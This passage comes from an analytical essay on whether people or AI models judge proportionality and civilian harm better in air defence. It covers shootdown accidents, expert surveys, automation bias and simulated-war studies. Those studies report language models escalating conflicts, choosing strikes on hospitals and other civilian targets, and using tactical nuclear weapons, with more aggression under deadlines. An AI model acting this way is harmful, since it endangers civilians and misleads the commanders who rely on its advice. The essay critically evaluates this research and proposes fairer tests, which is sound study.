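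| Flight 752, 2020 | 176 | The operator | Operators, who misaligned the equipment and fired without permission |

Two of the four mistaken shootdowns were caused mainly by operators, and two by the interaction between operators and software. The two caused mainly by operators account for 466 of the 469 deaths, but mostly because the aircraft were airliners.

These shares depend on judgement. Poor displays may have contributed to the Vincennes disaster, and the operator in Iran relied on a misleading bearing, so someone could reasonably count all four as failures of interaction. Hawley traces even the Patriot crews' mistakes to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders made years earlier.

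Five well-known cases also don't show how often each kind of failure happens, because they omit less deadly accidents, such as the one in December 2024 when USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes that to many problems, some systemic. A fair comparison would also need to account for how many hours batteries spent in each mode and how many civilian aircraft were nearby. Automatic modes may have killed few airline passengers partly because crews used them where few airliners were flying.

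The cases show that human control is not enough to protect civilians. People decided to fire in both of the worst disasters. Operators also had authority over the Patriot system in 2003, but they either approved what the software suggested or did not understand what their order would make the system do.

### How many lives interception has saved

In 2003, Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board judged eight interceptions successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of the nine missiles caused deaths or damage. Patriot also killed three airmen by mistake. Its interception record is good, but it doesn't measure how many lives the system saved.

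The best estimates of Iron Dome's effects come from comparing wars. Michael Armstrong, an operations researcher at Brock University in Canada, estimated in 2018 that Iron Dome intercepted 59 to 75 per cent of threatening rockets during the 2014 Gaza war and prevented three to six deaths and 120 to 250 injuries. Israel usually claims a success rate of around 90 per cent.

The Israeli military counted about 735 interceptions in that war. On Armstrong's figures, it took about 120 to 250 interceptions to save one life, so each launch saved far fewer lives than the 4.8 in the invented drone example. Most rockets from Gaza had small warheads, and sirens sent people to shelters, so there were few deaths to prevent. Debris that killed one person per 100 interceptions would have outweighed the lives saved, though not necessarily the injuries prevented.

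Armstrong's estimate is uncertain because rockets, shelters and warning systems changed between the wars he compared. People may also take fewer precautions when they trust the interceptors, so removing the interceptors could change behaviour as well as the number of explosions. His figures do not apply to a large ballistic missile aimed at a city, which can kill many more people than a small rocket.

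Estimates can also be wrong about whether an interception succeeded. The Army initially claimed that Patriot had stopped most of the Iraqi Scud missiles it engaged in 1991. The physicist Theodore Postol studied video of the engagements and told Congress in 1992 that it suggested a very high miss rate. Some of the Scuds broke up in flight, so a bright flash near the debris could look like a success even if the warhead still reached the ground. Counting every flash as a destroyed warhead would have credited Patriot with saving people the Scuds would have missed anyway, or people they still hit.

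## Whether people or AI models judge proportionality better

Air-defence crews have misread displays and trusted software too much, but these are mostly factual mistakes, so they don't show whether people who have the facts right can tell when harm to civilians is excessive. Positions on machines and force depend on whether people can do this. Zając relies on commanders to set sensible limits, opponents of delegation want a person to weigh each attack, and Arkin compares machines with soldiers.

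### What experts call excessive

De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020), in *Unreliable Protection*, gave the same two cases to 289 academics who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 American civilians with neither background. One case was an attack on the enemy's main headquarters and the other an attack on a fairly small air base. In both cases, the researchers stated that no less harmful attack would achieve the same result, so that respondents would not confuse proportionality with necessity.

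Participants who accepted that the target was legitimate could then allow the attack only if it endangered no civilians, allow it almost regardless of how many civilians would die, give the largest number of civilian deaths they would accept, or say that they had no reasoned answer. Some participants first judged an attack that might kill 30 civilians, which let the researchers see whether that number influenced the limits participants gave.

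The academics and officers understood the principle in the abstract. They chose the two extreme answers less often than the civilians did, and on average they accepted more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base. But they disagreed on how many deaths to accept. *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019), an earlier report on the experiment, gives the limits set by those who named a number.

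| Most civilian deaths accepted | Headquarters: median | Headquarters: middle half of answers | Air base: median | Air base: middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 | 50 to 500 | 50 | 15 to 100 |
| Officers | 50 | 30 to 200 | 50 | 20 to 100 |
| Civilians | 47.5 | 10 to 100 | 40 | 12 to 100 |

At least half of these academics would allow an attack on the headquarters that would kill 100 civilians, and at least a quarter would forbid it. Among the officers, at least half would forbid it and at least a quarter would allow it. A few participants gave very high limits, which raised the officers' average limit for the headquarters to 11,448.

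Answers differed by nationality, but officers' combat experience and academics' discipline made no real difference. Statman and colleagues divided the width of the middle half of the answers by the median, and treated a result of 1 or less as reasonable agreement. No group met that threshold, though academics from outside the United States came closest, at 1.15 for the headquarters. The figure for American officers was 5.43 for the same target.

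According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, Israeli officers accepted fewer civilian deaths in a survey than American officers did. The survey predates the rules Israel adopted in October 2023, and an officer may approve attacks in a war that he would have rejected on a questionnaire.

The figure of 30 deaths influenced the academics' limits, as did the order in which they read the two cases, though both details were irrelevant. The officers seemed resistant to such details.

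None of this proves that any individual judged badly. Mordechai Kremnitzer, a legal scholar who commented on the 2019 report, attributes the disagreement partly to the vagueness of the rule, partly to different moral views about killing civilians, and partly to different estimates of what destroying the target would achieve. People who disagree about the value of a headquarters may still agree about how to weigh lives. Kremnitzer suggests expressing military advantage as lives saved wherever possible, because lives are easier to compare with lives. This is much more practical for an air-defence battery than for an attack on a headquarters, so experts might agree more about the battery. They would still need to agree on a ratio, which McMahan and Rodin do not provide.

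The international lawyer Amichai Cohen thinks the search for a number is a mistake. In his view, the rule protects civilians mainly by making commanders gather intelligence, plan carefully, give warnings and investigate afterwards. He points out that international courts have never convicted anyone only because too many civilians died. In the few convictions for disproportionate attacks, the attackers had also failed to take precautions. Software can help with several of the duties he lists, and inspectors can check whether it did. But a commander who has done all of this and expects 20 civilian deaths still has to decide whether to attack.

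Three of the researchers returned to the problem in *In Bello Proportionality*. They doubted that experts who disagree this much can give commanders useful guidance, and proposed using virtue ethics, which asks how a person of good character would act. This approach would be hard to apply to software, except by judging the people who configured it.

The disagreement is a problem for both Zając and his critics. Two commanders could reasonably set limits of 50 and 500 deaths for an attack on the same headquarters, and each commander's machine would then apply the limit it was given. But officers would still disagree if they decided each attack personally. Software could at least apply one limit everywhere, though that limit could still be wrong.

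### Whether supervisors catch a machine's mistakes

A common compromise is to have the machine make a recommendation and a person check it. This works only if the person can tell a good recommendation from a bad one. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. The opposite mistake, "algorithm aversion", is rejecting a machine's advice when it is better than one's own judgement.

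In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested whether people trust AI advice too much or too little, using a survey experiment with 1,000 adults in each of nine countries. Participants identified aircraft, received advice from either a person or an AI system, and could then change their answers. The researchers varied how well tested and trained they said the adviser was.

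Knowledge of AI affected trust unevenly, as the researchers expected. People who knew the least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little more tended to rely on it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty, general trust in AI and the adviser's described competence also made a difference.

A short training course could therefore worsen a supervisor's judgement if it teaches her enough to trust the system but not enough to recognise when it fails. Experience with failures does not guarantee better judgement either. Horowitz and Kahn cite a study by Chong and colleagues (2022) in which people often blamed themselves for an AI system's poor performance and kept relying on it. They also cite research showing that people can lose trust in a very reliable system after a single failure.

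The participants were members of the public. Horowitz and Kahn argue that this matters little, because fairly junior personnel would do such a task and there is no reason to think they would differ from the public. That seems doubtful for crews who have spent years watching radar screens. The participants also faced no danger, and their mistakes could not kill anyone.

But people can defer to machines even when they feel in danger. In "Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios" (2016), Robinette and colleagues staged a fire emergency with an alarm and smoke, and had a robot guide people out. All 26 participants followed it, although half had just seen it navigate badly.

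In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) studied accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot, Boeing and Airbus airliners, and US Army and Navy air defences. They warn that automation bias can lead even knowledgeable people to make obvious errors, and recommend changes to training, design and procedures.

The earlier airliner example shows how good a supervisor may need to be. In one week, the software raised about ten correct alarms and five false ones, each false one for an airliner carrying 150 people. Firing at every alarm would be expected to save 38 people and kill 605. If an operator stopped half the false alarms and wrongly rejected one correct one, firing at the rest would save about 34 people and kill about 303, so the city would still be better off if the battery never fired. The operator would have to stop about 94 per cent of the false alarms for the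 battery to save more people than it killed.

If the software is right more often than its human supervisor and she has no other information, deferring to it saves lives. She is most useful when she has information the software lacks, for example that an airliner has just reported a broken transponder.

Identifying an aircraft also has a right answer, which a supervisor can sometimes check. When software recommends accepting eight civilian deaths to destroy a radar, she may have only her own view to check it against. That view may no longer be independent once she has seen the software's figure, since a figure of 30 influenced even academics who study war.

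### AI models in simulated wars

Researchers have mostly tested AI models by putting them in charge of fictional countries. In "Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making" (2024), Rivera and colleagues had models control eight nations in simulated crises and scored how far the conflicts escalated. All five models escalated, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. The models were of the GPT-4 generation, so the results are now mainly of historical interest, but other researchers have reused the method.

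Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, adapted it to study which targets models choose. The scenario begins after Oceana has launched a surprise attack on its neighbour Eastland, causing over 400 casualties. Four other countries, including a powerful ally of Eastland and a weak mediator, must decide how to respond. The same AI model controls all six countries.

The simulation lasts 14 days. Each day, every country can send messages and choose up to three actions from a list of 30, which ranges from peace talks to air strikes. The list includes five kinds of strike on military targets, five on civilian targets, and five on "dual-use" targets such as ports and power stations, which serve both soldiers and civilians. A model, given another prompt, summarises each day's consequences before the next day begins.

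Drinkall ran the simulation 30 times with each of three models. A third of the runs were set in the South China Sea, a third in eastern Europe and a third in the Middle East, with everything else unchanged.

| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one strike on a civilian target | 66.7% | About a third | 16.7% |
| Strikes on civilian targets per run | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
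| Strikes on dual-use targets per run | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Average casualty value, days 1 to 4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Average casualty value, days 10 to 14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

The region had little effect on how often models attacked civilian targets. The choice of model mattered much more, although the differences between models in dual-use strikes could be due to chance.

All three models became more destructive over time. Across the three, the average casualty value rose from 16.5 in the first four days to 27.7 in the last five. The chance that a run included a strike on a civilian target on a given day rose from 2.5 to 25.3 per cent.

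### What the casualty values measure

To assign these values, Drinkall searched records of conflicts from 2015 to 2024 for attacks on each kind of target, picked the three with the most civilian deaths and averaged their death tolls. This gave 5 deaths for a bridge, 10 for a power facility, 30 for a railway station, 210 for a hospital and 221 for a residential area. He calls the values a measure of how much civilian harm the models tolerate, which is hard to accept given how he assigned them.

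The values are therefore much closer to worst cases than to forecasts. They can also depend heavily on a single attack. The hospital value of 210 is the mean of three attacks that killed 60, 100 and 471 people, whereas the median is 100. The study also labels two of the values inconsistently. One table gives 64 deaths for a commercial airport and 86 for a refugee camp, while the appendix gives 64 for a refugee camp and 86 for a school.

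A bigger problem is that the models did not see these numbers. The instructions described a strike on a refugee camp as causing extensive civilian harm, but did not estimate how many people would die. Each target has a fixed value, so the average can rise only when models choose different targets. The rise from 16.5 to 27.7 shows that they shifted to more harmful kinds of target, not that they accepted a prediction of 28 deaths.

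The models' average of 27.7 is a score that Drinkall calculated afterwards, so it isn't directly comparable with real casualty cut-offs, which applied to predictions for particular strikes. Drinkall cites an American cut-off of 30 for the 2003 invasion of Iraq and one of 35 for urban strikes in Afghanistan in 2008.

The study also tests proportionality only indirectly. Deliberately attacking a refugee camp is illegal however few people it kills, so no weighing is required. A strike on a port used by the enemy's navy does require weighing. But the models had no casualty estimate and only a one-line description of what the strike would achieve, which is too little for even a good military lawyer to judge whether the harm was excessive.

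The strikes on civilian targets are still a serious finding, because an officer would have good reason not to ask a model about difficult cases if it sometimes chooses to bomb a hospital. However, these strikes were a small part of what the models did. Six countries taking three actions a day for 14 days can take 252 actions. Choosing those actions at random from the list would produce 42 strikes on civilian targets, while Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47.

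### How the set-up may have shaped the results

Drinkall accepts that his design probably influenced the models. Half the actions on the list were strikes, which may have encouraged violence. He told each model to act as if its decisions affected real people, but did not mention the laws of war. A sentence forbidding attacks on civilians might have prevented most of those attacks, or the models might have ignored it after ten days of fighting. Testing the models with and without that sentence would show how much of their behaviour comes from the instructions rather than the models themselves.

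Using one model for all six countries may also have made the conflicts worse. Each country sees what the others have done, so one aggressive choice can lead to five responses from copies of the same model. An AI adviser to one government would face people and other countries' software, which could slow escalation or speed it up.

Another approach is to give a model an unlawful order and see whether it refuses. Drinkall describes such work by Mavi and colleagues (2025) and argues that refusing an obvious crime is not enough. A model may reject an order to bomb a hospital and still pick the hospital from a list of targets when the country it represents is losing.

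Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, tested newer models in "AI Arms and Influence" (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model chose to give in. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

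Models used nuclear weapons far more often in Payne's simulations than in Rivera's, but this does not show that models have become more warlike, because Payne set up confrontations between two nuclear powers, while Rivera's eight countries had many other things to do. The effect of the deadline matters more for air defence, where there is nearly always one. A model that behaves well in an unhurried test may behave differently when it is told that a missile will land in 90 seconds.

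### Whether newer models would do the same

GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 are no longer their makers' best models, and the three models Payne tested all came out in 2025. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of how models released in 2026 choose targets or judge incidental harm.

Drinkall's percentages should not be applied to those models. Llama 3.1 attacked civilian targets in four times as many runs as Gemini 2.5, so results for one model are a poor guide to another, even within the same generation. Gemini 2.5, the newest of the three, did best, but three models from three companies are too few to establish that models are improving. A model can also become better at planning without becoming more careful about civilians.

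Scale AI has adapted Meta's Llama 3 into Defense Llama, a product for planning military operations. Extra training might make such a model more reluctant to attack civilians or more willing to use force. Drinkall thinks the risks he found could plausibly persist after retraining, but he did not test any military versions.

The rise over time is more likely to carry over than any particular number. It appeared in all three models, and it gives armed forces a reason to test a model over a long exercise instead of asking it single questions. No human players took part, so it is unknown whether people would have shown the same rise. The political scientist John Emery, whose work Drinkall cites, suggests that abstract computer war games may lead people to escalate too, because the players do not feel the human consequences.

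"Human vs. Machine" (2024) is a rare study with human players. Lamparth and colleagues compared teams drawn from 214 national security experts with AI models simulating such teams in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. People and models broadly agreed, but they differed significantly on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. Changes in the scenario also strongly affected the models' choices. The study used older models and did not test casualty judgements.

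### What a fair comparison would need

A fair test would score each part of a proportionality judgment separately. For casualty estimates, researchers could test people and models on a random sample of past strikes that investigators have checked on the ground, giving both only the information analysts had before each strike. They would have to leave out any strike that might be in a model's training data, which would exclude most of the famous ones.

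Nobody can score judgements about excessive harm in that way, but researchers could apply the three tests that De Wijze and colleagues used on people. They could check whether different models agree, whether a model accepts more harm for a more valuable target, and whether irrelevant figures change its answer. They should also ask people and models the same question twice in different words. At little expense, they could give current models the headquarters and air-base cases to see whether the models' limits fall inside the range that the experts gave.

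A comparison should give the human commander the support available in practice, which normally includes staff and a legal adviser. Testing a model against an officer working alone would favour the model. The time allowed should also match the task, because people may do better than a model when they have an hour and worse when they have ten seconds. An armed force needs to know how they compare in both cases.

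Most proposed systems combine a person with a machine, so the test needs at least three groups: people alone, models alone, and people supervising models. Researchers would plant errors in the models' advice and count how many the supervisors caught. The errors would have to be as rare as they are in service. If every third recommendation were wrong, supervisors would stay more alert than any crew can during months of uneventful duty.

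Whoever writes the models' instructions could also favour either side. To prevent this, supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons could each write a version before the test, and the researchers could publish the results for both. The researchers should report the worst runs as well as the average, since a model that is usually careful but bombs a hospital in one run out of six is not safe to use.

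Measuring how often rare mistakes happen requires very large tests. In the earlier example, software had to mistake no more than about one airliner in 1,600 for a drone. To be 95 per cent confident that it met that standard, testers would need it to classify about 4,800 airliners without a mistake. A computer can do that in an afternoon, but a crew taking a minute over each airliner would need 80 hours, so testers would probably have to combine the records of many crews.

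The scoring should count deaths from holding fire as well as deaths from firing. Otherwise, a model that never fired would get a perfect score even while drones hit the city. Researchers should also publish the results with several different weights for deaths that the defender causes, because a model could outscore the crew when all deaths count equally but score worse when those deaths count five times as much as others.

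No simulation can reproduce the pressure of a real attack. Armed forces could get closer to real conditions by running a model alongside working crews, with the same radar data but no control over the launcher, and recording what it would have done. This would expose the model to the usual mixture of airliners, friendly aircraft and faulty transponders. In peacetime, such a trial would mostly measure how often the model would have fired at something harmless, since only a war would show how it handled real attacks.
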